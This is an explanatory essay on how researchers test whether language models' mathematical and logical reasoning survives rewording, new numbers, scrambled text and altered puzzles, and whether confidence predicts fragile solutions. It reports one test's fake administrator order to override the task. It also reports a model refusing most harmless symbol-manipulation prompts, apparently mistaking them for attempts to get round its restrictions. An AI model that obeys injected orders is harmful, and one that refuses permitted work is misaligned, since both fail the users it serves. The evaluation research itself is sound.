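A drop can come from at least four sources, and they support different conclusions about the model. Here they are for the pen problem:

| What the change disturbs | Example | What a drop suggests | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of the text | 12, 8 and 15 become 17, 6 and 15 | The model had seen the problem and recalled its answer | Use new problems of the same difficulty |
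| Arithmetic load | 12 × 8 becomes 127 × 86 | The model knows the method but makes slips | Give it a calculator |
| Reading | The letters of every word run backwards | The model never recovered the problem | Ask it to restate the problem before solving it |
| Attention | Five of the pens are blue | The model used information it should have ignored | Have people confirm that the information is irrelevant |

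One change can affect several things at once. Changing the numbers in a problem isolates the effect of memory only if the new numbers are about as easy to calculate with as the old ones, and it isn't clear that this was true of GSM-Symbolic.

### New numbers

Ivanova and colleagues examined an example template from the GSM-Symbolic paper. In the original problem, 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and 14 bouncy balls make 62 toys. The template sets the total between 100 and 500 and the number of bouncy balls between 85 and 200, so it cannot generate the original problem. Yet Mirzadeh and colleagues report checking that the original values met every condition.

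Models make more arithmetic errors with larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two small models got plain additions right, then estimated how often they would get all three steps of the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9-point drop the model showed on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

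This is a single template, and it may not be typical. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that they kept their number ranges close to those in GSM8K and that the models' arithmetic stayed accurate within them. Harder arithmetic may explain much of the drop for the weakest models, and memory may explain some of the rest. A tester can separate these two effects by replacing each number with one that has the same number of digits, and by keeping the number of carries in each sum the same.

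A model's confidence should fall somewhat when new numbers make the arithmetic harder. If 12 × 8 − 15 becomes 1,274 × 836 − 559, the method is the same but a slip is more likely, so a test should not require confidence to stay exactly the same.

Drawing versions at random can miss the hardest ones for a model, so Mondorf and colleagues searched for them. They measured how far a model's internal activity while writing a response was from its activity during 200 correct responses to other versions of the same problem. The greater the distance, the harder the version is likely to be. The search changes one variable at a time, keeps the 16 highest-scoring versions, and repeats this for 15 rounds.

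Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0% lower on the versions found this way than on the original problems, and 2.2% lower on versions drawn at random. For Llama-3.2-3B, the drops were 17.6% and 9.7%. Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest drop on the versions found this way, 2.3%, but its accuracy on the hardest 5% of its versions was only 42%.

These figures are close to a worst case, so they overstate how often an ordinary user would see a failure. But the search's success suggests that hard versions cluster. If failures were scattered at random among the versions, changing one number in a failed version would usually produce one the model solves, and the search would do little better than luck. In the researchers' examples, moderately difficult versions mostly led to small arithmetic errors, while the most difficult ones led to severe failures. Arithmetic load is therefore probably part of the explanation,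 but it doesn't seem to be all of it.

The models' token probabilities barely predicted these failures. Mondorf and colleagues tried two measures that can serve as a kind of confidence. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a response were, and self-certainty measures how heavily the model favoured some tokens over others. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.48 and self-certainty with 0.54 to 0.56, all close to chance. By these measures, Llama was about as confident in its wrong solutions as in its right ones. The difficulty score, which is based on the model's internal activity, reached 0.74 to 0.80, but it is little help with a user's question because calculating it requires a set of correct responses to the same problem.

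Training can at least partly fix the weakness. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on solutions to versions it had failed, then tested it on templates it hadn't seen. Accuracy rose from 69% to 83% when they trained it on the hardest third of these failures, but only to 73% with the easiest third. All the models in the study are from 2024, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current ones.

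### New names and number formats

Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" makes the arithmetic no harder, so a failure has to come from somewhere else. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, tested this on 677 pairs of problems from GSM8K. In 341 pairs they changed the characters' names, and in 336 they changed the format of the numbers. They counted a flip when a model solved the original and failed the new version:

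| Model | Flips with new names | Flips with new number formats |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These figures appear to be shares of all the pairs, not of the problems that a model first got right, so they aren't comparable with the flip rates in *Who Flips?*. They also leave out answers that changed from wrong to right. A model with an independent 50% chance of solving each version would go from right to wrong on 25% of the pairs, even if the new versions were no harder. The figures for new names are mostly below 25%, so they show that the models' answers were unstable, but not that accuracy fell.

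Mistral's accuracy certainly fell when the number formats changed. If 63.1% of the pairs flipped from right to wrong, Mistral solved at least 63.1% of the originals and at most 36.9% of the new versions, a drop of at least 26 points. The quantities stayed the same, so Mistral either read "5 dollars" less accurately than "$5" or relied on having memorized the exact text.

To find the source of the flips, Han and colleagues then read off the token that each layer would have predicted, and found the first layer where the predictions for the original and changed problems differed. In all three models, this happened about two layers earlier when the answer flipped than when it didn't. When the answer flipped, the gap between the two sets of predictions also grew in more of the later layers, but this growth predicted flips only modestly, with an AUROC of at most 0.68.

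They also tried to repair the flips by patching, which means copying internal activity from the run on the original problem into the run on the changed one. They copied only the activity at the words that differed. This restored the right answer for 43 of 60 flips in Llama, but only 3 of 60 in Mistral and none in Qwen. Llama's failures therefore seem to pass through a few identifiable places in the network, while Mistral's and Qwen's seem to be spread throughout it.

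In another experiment, they switched off one component of one layer at a time and counted a flip as repaired if doing so in any layer gave the right answer. Each model has 28 or 32 layers, so there were many chances to get the right answer by luck. Repairs designed to work on new problems did much worse. Adding a fixed correction to the model's activity repaired 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. This order fits Han and colleagues' view that concentrated failures are easier to fix, but with only three models it could be a coincidence.

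### Different degrees of rewording

Measuring how much rewording a model can tolerate requires testing more than one small change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) took the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based and changed them in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. A language model wrote the changes, and automatic checks rejected about a fifth of them, which left 4,473 tests.

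Golsefid summarizes the results with a "stability" score, which is accuracy weighted by how much of the text had changed:

stability = Σ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) × (share of text changed) / Σ (share of text changed)

If a model solves a version with 40% of its text changed and fails one with 10% changed, its accuracy is 50% but its stability is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.80. Here are the scores of the four models, which came out in 2024 and 2025:

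| Kind of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary accuracy) | .980 | .943 | .893 | .723 |
| Paraphrase | .965 | .917 | .867 | .685 |
| Misspellings and other noise | .989 | .935 | .853 | .472 |
| Layout | .985 | .946 | .812 | .732 |
| Irrelevant sentences | .966 | .947 | .683 | .729 |
| Padding | .990 | .934 | .648 | .776 |
| Conflicting instructions | .871 | .740 | .692 | .561 |
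| Question made unanswerable | .695 | .662 | .709 | .768 |

The two stronger models stayed within three points of their ordinary accuracy under paraphrase, noise, new layouts, irrelevant sentences and padding. GPT-4o mini's accuracy changed little under paraphrase but fell by more than 20 points when the problem contained extra material. Differences of a few points are probably due to chance. Phi-4-mini, for example, scored 5 points higher with padding than without it.

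Conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's order to override the task, worsened the performance of all four models. Golsefid expects a model to keep solving the original problem, but a model that obeys an order at the end of a prompt may still be able to solve it. The result probably reflects which instructions a model follows more than how it reasons.

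The unanswerable questions are a sensitivity test, because the right response is to point out the problem. The models did this in 92% to 95% of cases when essential information was missing. When the premise was impossible, three of the four did so in 7% or 8% of cases, and in most of the others they calculated an answer.

All the other changes kept the original numbers and answer, so a model that recognised the problem and remembered its answer could pass those tests without doing any arithmetic. The stronger models' good scores are therefore evidence that they read well and ignore distractions, but the scores don't rule out that the models remembered the answers.

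### Logic puzzles in different words

Puzzles that a program generates from scratch avoid this difficulty, since no model can have seen them before. Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, used 2-SAT, a type of puzzle in which every rule offers two options and at least one of them must hold. The question is whether all the rules can hold together. Suppose Ann and Bob must each join the red or the blue team:

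1. Ann is on red or Bob is on red.
2. Ann is on red or Bob is on blue.
3. Ann is on blue or Bob is on red.
4. Ann is on blue or Bob is on blue.

Whichever team Bob joins, the first two rules put Ann on red and the last two put her on blue, so no arrangement satisfies every rule. The puzzles used in the tests had up to 200 rules, and the contradiction could depend on a long chain of them.

The researchers gave the puzzles to seven open models with 14 to 120 billion parameters. They wrote the rules using six fixed sentence patterns, about things like teams, locked doors and party guests, and accuracy was similar for all six. When another language model instead wrote each rule as a paragraph of a spy, heist or detective story, accuracy dropped by about 25 points.

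The stories could have misstated some rules. An automatic checker compared each paragraph with its rule and sent back those that didn't match, but if it wrongly passed one paragraph in a hundred, about 40% of 50-rule stories would contain at least one faulty rule. But Es-sebbani and colleagues report that models could recover the rules when explicitly told to. This suggests that most of the loss came from models often not extracting the rules from the story before they started to reason.

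Other changes affected the models in ways that wouldn't affect a program solving the puzzle step by step. Shuffling the rules changed accuracy in every family of puzzles, and improved it in one. The researchers also doubled a 50-rule puzzle by adding a copy of it with new names. The copy can't affect the answer, yet the doubled puzzle was about as hard for the models as one with 100 different rules. The models' reasoning text rarely mentioned the repetition.

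The study also shows that a model can pass a surface-change test simply by favoring one answer. Llama-3.3-70B tended to call any set of rules possible, including 88.3% of the impossible ones. On one family of ten-rule puzzles, all of them possible, it gave the right verdict every time, but when Es-sebbani and colleagues asked for an arrangement that satisfied the rules, it produced a valid one only 1.7% of the time. Renaming would not have changed its verdict. Asking for the arrangement as well as the verdict catches this problem.

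### Irrelevant clauses, revisited

The kiwi problem is still the best-known evidence that a surface change can lead a model to a wrong answer. In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which was then a frontier model. Mirzadeh and colleagues hadn't released their altered problems, so the new study used Claude Opus 4.6 to add an irrelevant clause to each of 1,000 problems, 945 of which were usable.

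With all 945 clauses, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study, where GPT-4o fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. The researchers then had GPT-5.5 check whether each clause was irrelevant, and it approved only 117. With those, accuracy dropped by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

Many of the rejected clauses do seem to change the problem. In one, three of a player's baskets were "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which should lower his score. An approved clause offers a discount on purchases larger than the one in the question. A model that ignored that discount but lowered the player's score would be reading carefully, yet the original test would have marked the lower score wrong.

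This replication undermines the claim that current models blindly turn every number into an operation, but it has weaknesses. With 117 problems and accuracy around 95%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a real drop of 3 or 4 points could go unnoticed. GPT-5.5 may also have labelled a clause ambiguous for the same reason that the other models were misled by it, which would remove the hardest fair cases along with the unfair ones. A second AI checker approved 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.32), though the drops in accuracy were indistinguishable from zero with either checker.

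The researchers argue that models subtract the small kiwis because they reasonably treat any detail the questioner mentions as relevant. That defence is fair for some clauses but less convincing here, because the question asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and small ones still count. Human judgements would settle more of these cases than a third AI checker. A tester could give each problem to several people and keep only the clauses that nobody uses in the calculation.

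### Scrambled text and frontier models

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used harder problems, which leave more room for failure, from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They rewrote the problems with 13 fixed rules. Some rules are mild, such as putting "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. Others alternate the words of two problems, write the text along a zigzag in a grid, or reverse the letters of each word, so that "12 pens" becomes "21 snep". Each prompt explained the rule if the model needed it. The changes kept the mathematics the same, and a program could undo each one exactly.

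GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Open models dropped much more, by 53% for Nemotron-7B and 47% for Qwen3-30B. All the models did fairly well when the changes replaced or added words without reordering them. The open models failed mostly on reversed text and grids. Some scored zero when the rule split the text into single letters, which breaks up the tokens that models learn in training.

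These drops are weak evidence about mathematical reasoning, because a model that can't unscramble a problem can't solve it. Gemini scored 99% on the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth across a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Its mathematical ability was presumably the same both times. Responses that reached the 32,000-token limit also counted as wrong, and unscrambling uses tokens that the model may need for the solution.

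Claude Opus 4.6 had an average drop of 52%, about as large as those of the weakest open models. Unlike theirs, its drop came from refusing to answer most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training caused it to misclassify these prompts as attempts to get round its restrictions. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a user who needs an answer, but the resulting score is almost useless as a measure of reasoning, because nobody knows how Claude would have done on the problems it refused. Leaving out the refusals wouldn't give a fair score either, because the prompts it accepted may have been easier. A tester should report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

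Golikov and colleagues tested attention without any unscrambling by putting several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scoring only the last. Every open model they tested, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem as more problems preceded it. The frontier models lost less accuracy. In the open models whose internals the researchers examined, the middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while solving the last one. This fits the idea that a model's own earlier reasoning distracts it, but the researchers didn't remove that attention to see whether accuracy recovered.

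The strongest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from early 2026. Mondorf and colleagues combined new numbers with a search for the hardest versions, but they tested models from 2024. None of the experiments on the three newer models did both. Until someone runs that search on a frontier model, we won't know how badly it does on its worst versions, even if its average drop is small.

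## Small changes that should alter the answer

A model that remembered the answer 81 and ignored everything else would still be right when a tester renamed the shop, reworded the story or made five of the pens blue. To catch it, the tester has to make a small edit after which the old answer, or the method behind it, is wrong. Here are three such edits to the pen problem, where the shop sells 12 boxes of 8 pens and customers return 15 pens:

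| Edit | Right response |
|---|---|
| Customers return 16 pens | 80, by the same method |
| Customers return 15 pens and the shop resells 10 of them | 91, by a method with an extra step |
| Customers return 15 boxes | Customers can't return more boxes than the shop sold |

A model that ignores the edit answers 81 every time. With the 15 boxes, a model can also go wrong by calculating 96 − 120 = −24, which accounts for the edit but not for whether the story makes sense. Most of the models in Golsefid's tests made this kind of mistake. A good response points out that the story is impossible, and might add that the answer is 81 if the user meant 15 pens.

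### Edits that break the method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of American school competition problems. Twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each problem, changing as few words as possible. One version kept the method of solution, the other made it unusable, and both had a new answer. A second annotator checked every new answer. These are the scores of six of the 18 models:

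| Model | Original | Method still works | Method no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The wrong solutions are better evidence of how often models keep using an old method. The drops in the last column don't measure this, because the annotators deliberately made those versions harder, and even a model with no memory of the originals would do worse on them.

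In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in a row is 10/120, or 1/12. In the edited version, they present in a set order, and the second presenter has to sit next to both the first and the third. The three still have to sit in a row, but now with the second presenter in the middle, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out that the three must sit in a row, then used the count from the original problem and answered 1/12. Over 20 runs, it got the problem right ten times, and three of its ten mistakes were of this kind.

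In another original problem, the task is to find every whole number that satisfies an equation. The edited version has a different equation and requires only the smallest solution, which is 10. In 5 of 20 runs, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13. It had followed the original instruction to find every solution, which wasn't in the prompt.

Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors from each of these two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memory of the original. If o1-mini's 20 errors were typical, memory would account for about 8 points of its 16-point drop. That estimate is uncertain, because 8 errors out of 20 is compatible with a true share from about 19% to 64%, and because someone judged the cause of each error by reading it.

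Repeating the answer to the original problem accounted for less than 10% of the errors for all but three models. Claude wasn't one of the three, so a tester who looked only for repeated answers would miss most of the cases in which Claude fell back on the original problem.

Showing a model the original problem with its solution helped nearly all the models when the same method still worked on the changed problem. When the method no longer worked, seeing the solution corrected 24% to 40% of the large models' errors but also made them fail many problems they had solved without it, so most models gained less than 5 points. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and several now have much stronger successors, so the examples are more useful today than the scores.

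### Edits to a single number

A tester can look for recalled answers more directly by editing a problem so that the answer changes but the method stays the same. MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model in the same study, solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training portion of MATH, but only 7.3% after such edits. On problems from the test portion, it scored 5.2% before the edits and 7.8% after. Since only the score on the training problems fell, the model had probably memorised many of them.

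Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used single-number edits to investigate why models sometimes solve school word problems without writing any reasoning. The models might have worked out the answer internally, or they might have remembered it. The researchers took the problems that three small versions of DeepSeek-R1 had solved this way, in 11 languages. A program changed one number in each problem, usually by 1 or 2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased the original as a comparison. The models then had ten attempts at each version. These are the results for English:

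| Model size (parameters) | Old answer after the edit, no reasoning text | Old answer after the edit, with reasoning text | Right after paraphrase, no reasoning text | Right after paraphrase, with reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14 billion | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32 billion | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly recompute them. The evidence for memory is weaker than it looks, because a problem counted as a match if any of the ten attempts gave the old answer. A model that gives the old answer by accident in 3% of attempts will do so at least once in ten attempts on about 26% of problems (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Such accidents are fairly likely when the old and new answers are close together.

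Some edits also left the answer unchanged. If the question is how many boxes of 8 a shop needs for 81 pens, changing 81 to 82 still gives 11 boxes. The researchers estimate, based on a check with Gemini, that the answer stayed the same in around 10% of cases, which could explain about half of the 32-billion-parameter model's matches with reasoning text.

The results for Swahili also count against memory as the main explanation. The models had presumably seen these problems mostly in English, yet without reasoning text they gave the old answer more often in Swahili (37% to 52%). They may have read the edited number less reliably in Swahili, though the problems they had originally solved also differed between the languages.

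The evidence that the models recompute is incomplete too, because the study didn't count how often they gave the correct new answer. When the number of returned pens rises from 15 to 16, the correct answer changes from 81 to 80. A model that answered 70 would have neither recalled the old answer nor computed the new one. A clearer test would use one attempt per problem and report new answers, old answers and other answers separately.

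### Removing the question

Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, deleted the final sentence of each GSM8K problem, which usually contains the question. The 13 models still gave the original answer in between 20.2% (Gemma-2-2B) and 36.6% (GPT-4o) of cases. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 97.4% to 35.2%. The reasoning text was the same with and without the question, which is partly why Sun and colleagues suggest that the models rely on memory or complex pattern matching.

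But a reader can often guess the missing question. One shortened problem contains only the information that James runs three 60-metre sprints 3 times a week. Almost anyone who had to calculate something from this would calculate 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres, using the same steps as before. The other examples in the paper are similar.

The scores fit this explanation quite well. All 13 models, from 1.5-billion-parameter models to o3, scored 30% to 40% as high without the question as with it. If memory were responsible, this ratio would probably depend on which problems each company had trained on. A roughly constant ratio suggests instead that about a third of the problems have an obvious question. A tester could check this by giving the shortened problems to people who haven't seen the originals.

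The pen problem would be a poor choice for this test because its missing question is fairly obvious. A story that supports several equally natural questions would be better. For example, a shop might sell 12 boxes of red pens and 9 boxes of blue pens, with 8 pens in each box. The question could be how many pens the shop sold in total, how many were red, or how many more were red than blue. If a model reliably picked the question from a published version, but didn't favour that question in newly written stories of the same kind, it would probably be remembering the published version.

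### Unfamiliar rules

A tester can also keep the problem and change the rules for solving it. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this with 11 tasks, including addition in base 9. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. To add 27 and 35 in base 9:

1. 7 + 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so write 3 and carry 1.
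2. 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63.

A model that ignored the rule would answer 62. The tester has to choose sums with a carry, because 23 + 45, which has no carry, is 68 in both bases.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether models understood the rule, by asking for the next number after a given one. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, had these scores when it reasoned step by step:

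| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 98.0%* | 90.0%* | 100.0%* | 91.0%* | 100.0%* |
| Two-digit addition | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Two-digit addition after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

\* The check had no separate version with step-by-step reasoning.

GPT-4 could usually give the next number in base 9, so misunderstanding the rule doesn't explain most of its addition errors. It also added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rare. This suggests that its skill depended partly on how often it had seen a base. But it wasn't just reciting, since worked examples raised its base-9 score to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues also conclude that a model can both reason and recite.

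The unfamiliar rule may also make a task harder. People would probably be slower and less accurate in base 9, although Wu and colleagues expect them to manage with enough time. Matching the number of digits doesn't make the sums equivalent, because three digits go up to 999 in base 10 but only to the equivalent of 342 in base 7. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) notes this difference when it compares the two bases. It gives models 32 attempts at each problem, which helps to separate occasional slips from sums a model can't do.

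GPT-4 is an old model, and newer reasoning models can write out the carries at length. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) includes responses that correctly add 66 and 50 in base 7 to get 146. In some of the working, the models carry in base 7. In the rest, they convert the numbers to base 10, add 48 and 35 to get 83, and convert back. Converting is valid, but it can give a model the right answer even if it can't carry in an unfamiliar base. A few correct responses also don't show how often the models succeed.

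Related tests of reasoning models have had mixed results. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect at predicting what a program would do after a specified change. They scored under 50% when they had to infer a hidden fact from the program's behaviour and then work out what would have happened under different conditions. The first task is closer to Wu and colleagues' test, because both state the change outright. But *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which changes a rule inside standard problems, reports that some fine-tuned models ignored the new rule and relied on what they had memorised.

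### Altered versions of famous puzzles

Famous puzzles suit these tests because a model has almost certainly seen them and their solutions. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door, and switching to the remaining door wins two times out of three. *ICL Optimized Fragility* (2025) uses a variant in which the host opens no door and just offers to swap the contestant's door for door 2. Each door still has a one-in-three chance, so switching doesn't help, and a model that recommends it has solved the original puzzle instead. In a variant of another puzzle, the farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage has a boat with three secure compartments, so he can take everything across in one trip.

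Longer reasoning can make this mistake worse. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) alters Fibonacci's puzzle about a pair of breeding rabbits by making the pair "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A model without extended reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model's output mentioned the phrase but rejected its literal meaning as trivial. It then treated the infertility as temporary and went back to the Fibonacci sequence.

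It is harder to say how often models fail in this way. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used small edits to turn well-known puzzles into trivial ones, but the people making the edits had instructions to start again if large models still answered correctly. This guarantees a high failure rate, so the collection shows that such edits exist but not that a typical edit would fool a model.

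*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) allows a fairer comparison. It takes 30 riddles from the internet and removes the trick from each by changing a few words, then gives both versions to models and people. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the explanation is just that Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse has recognised the original riddle without properly reading the altered one.

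The tester also has to check that an altered puzzle has a solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that an earlier study of reasoning models had made a river-crossing puzzle harder by adding travellers without enlarging the three-person boat. The puzzle is impossible with more than five pairs of travellers, so no model could have passed those versions. A tester should include impossible puzzles only deliberately, and should give credit to a model that recognises them as impossible.

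### Could the model have assumed a typing error?

A model that sees an odd question may reasonably assume that the user made a mistake. Suppose that of every thousand people who send the cowboy riddle, four write "Monday" by accident and one writes it on purpose. Then 80% of the users who write "Monday" meant the famous version. The same could be true of the 15 boxes, since a user might easily type "boxes" for "pens".

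This defence works for a model that guesses what the user meant and mentions the guess, but it is a poor one for a model that silently answers a different question, because one extra sentence could cover both possibilities. It also doesn't apply to edits that leave the question looking normal. Nobody would suspect a typing error in a problem about 16 returned pens or three presenters at a round table, and an explicit instruction to use base 9 is hard to mistake for one.

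A tester can have the model restate each odd question before solving it. If the model writes "15 pens", it misread the question or corrected it without saying so. If it writes "15 boxes" and still answers 81, it read the words correctly but didn't use them. Restating the question may draw the model's attention to the edit, so the tester should compare results with and without this step. Wu and colleagues' next-number question similarly checks whether the model has understood an unfamiliar rule. It is a separate prompt, so it can't influence the model's answer to the sum.

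The tester can also tell the model that the wording is deliberate. If the failures disappear, the model was probably treating the change as a possible typing error, although the statement is also a hint to read carefully. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* uses a milder instruction when an altered puzzle has several plausible readings, asking the model to find the simplest valid solution.

The tester can run a control that gives no hint by putting the same oddity into a story that isn't famous. For example, the tester could ask how a plumber can arrive on Tuesday, stay for two days and leave on Thursday. This question is as strange as the one about the cowboy who leaves on Monday, but it has no well-known version that the user could have mistyped. If the model counts the days for the plumber but names the cowboy's horse, its familiarity with the riddle caused the error. The tester can then repeat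 the cowboy question with a note that "Monday" is correct, to find out whether the model was assuming a typo or reciting the riddle.

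## Whether confidence falls when the reasoning fails to transfer

Changing a problem shows whether a model can still solve it, but not whether the model's original confidence predicted the result. Suppose a model answers the pen problem with 95% confidence and then fails most versions with new numbers. Its method was unreliable, so if its confidence tracks the strength of its reasoning, it should have been less confident in its answer of 81 than in its answers to problems whose changed versions it also solves.

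High confidence in a fragile solution isn't always a mistake. A model that remembers this exact problem and its answer has good reason to be sure of 81, even if it can't solve the version with 17 boxes. A tester can reduce the effect of memory by using unpublished problems, or by asking the model how likely it is to solve the same problem with different numbers.

### How to measure it

The measurement has four steps:

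1. Collect problems that the model solves, and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Generate ten new versions of each problem from a template, with arithmetic about as hard as the original's.
3. Call a solution robust if the model solves at least eight versions and fragile if it solves fewer than five. Set the others aside.
4. Calculate the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random robust solution has higher confidence than a random fragile one.

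The first step leaves out wrong answers because models are often less confident in those. If they stayed in, a good score might only mean that the model notices its mistakes. Here is an invented example with six problems:

| Problem | Confidence in the original answer | New versions solved | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 10 of 10 | Robust |
| B | 95% | 9 of 10 | Robust |
| C | 90% | 10 of 10 | Robust |
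| D | 97% | 2 of 10 | Fragile |
| E | 90% | 4 of 10 | Fragile |
| F | 70% | 3 of 10 | Fragile |

Three robust and three fragile solutions make nine pairs. A scores higher than all three fragile solutions, B scores higher than E and F, and C scores higher than F and ties with E, which counts as half. The AUROC is 6.5 / 9 = 0.72. Randomly assigned labels would give an AUROC at least this high a quarter of the time, so a real test needs far more problems.

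The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so a model could score 1 by giving 99.1% to every robust solution and 99.0% to every fragile one. The average confidence is therefore worth reporting too. Here it is 94.7% for the robust solutions and 85.7% for the fragile ones. As a rough guide, a model that solves 20% of the versions of a problem, and can't tell which ones, should give each answer about 20%. The 97% for D was much too high unless the model remembered the answer or had some way of checking it.

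### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest attempt to predict fragile solutions, a competition at the 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference. AIMO is the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. Entrants in the new competition receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. They predict whether the model will also solve most of the changed versions, and they can use its internal activity and token probabilities as well as its answers.

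The organisers plan to use 180 olympiad-level problems, half of them previously unpublished, and at least eight models. Mathematicians turn each problem into a template with a program that calculates the answer. In one template, the solver must find the length of a segment in a triangle with sides BC, CA and AB, write it as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and give m + n. CA must be longer than BC, and BC must be more than twice as long as AB.

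These templates are harder to get right than those for school problems. The program for the triangle looks for the closest fraction with a denominator below 1,000, but the exact fraction can have a larger one. If BC is 11, CA is 13 and AB is 4, the segment is 3388/2505, so the answer, which is the sum of the numerator and denominator, is 5,893. The program cannot produce this number. Unless the organisers filter out such triangles, the correct answer will count as wrong, and a model's sound solution may count as fragile.

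An appendix gives examples of how far accuracy fell on changed problems. These are six of the nine:

| Model | Change | Accuracy on the original | Accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Problem made unsolvable | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Edit that exploits expert knowledge of the problem | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Same mathematics in a new setting | 60% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 | New names | 60% | 20% |
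| GPT-5.2 | Rewording | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |

These examples show that large drops can happen, but not how often, and the organisers presumably chose striking ones. Every figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, chance could easily explain Gemini's drop from six right answers to three, but not Qwen's drop from ten to one. However, Qwen's drop came from an unsolvable problem, which tests sensitivity rather than whether a method transfers. Four of the nine examples come from Qwen3.5 on a single problem, so if its 60% on the original was lucky, all four drops are overstated.

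Štefánik and colleagues built two simple classifiers for entrants to improve on and tested them on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The first used signals of uncertainty in the model's reasoning text and, at best, correctly distinguished robust from fragile solutions 69.2% of the time (± 10.1). The second, a probe of the model's internal activity at the last token of the problem, was correct 58.4% of the time (± 7.5). Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

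The first result is some evidence that uncertainty differs between robust and fragile solutions. But the ranges for the two classifiers overlap, so it isn't clear that the uncertainty signals are better than the probe. The classifier that uses these signals also learned how to combine them from labelled examples, so its result doesn't show that the model would state lower confidence in its fragile solutions, or that a user could see any difference.

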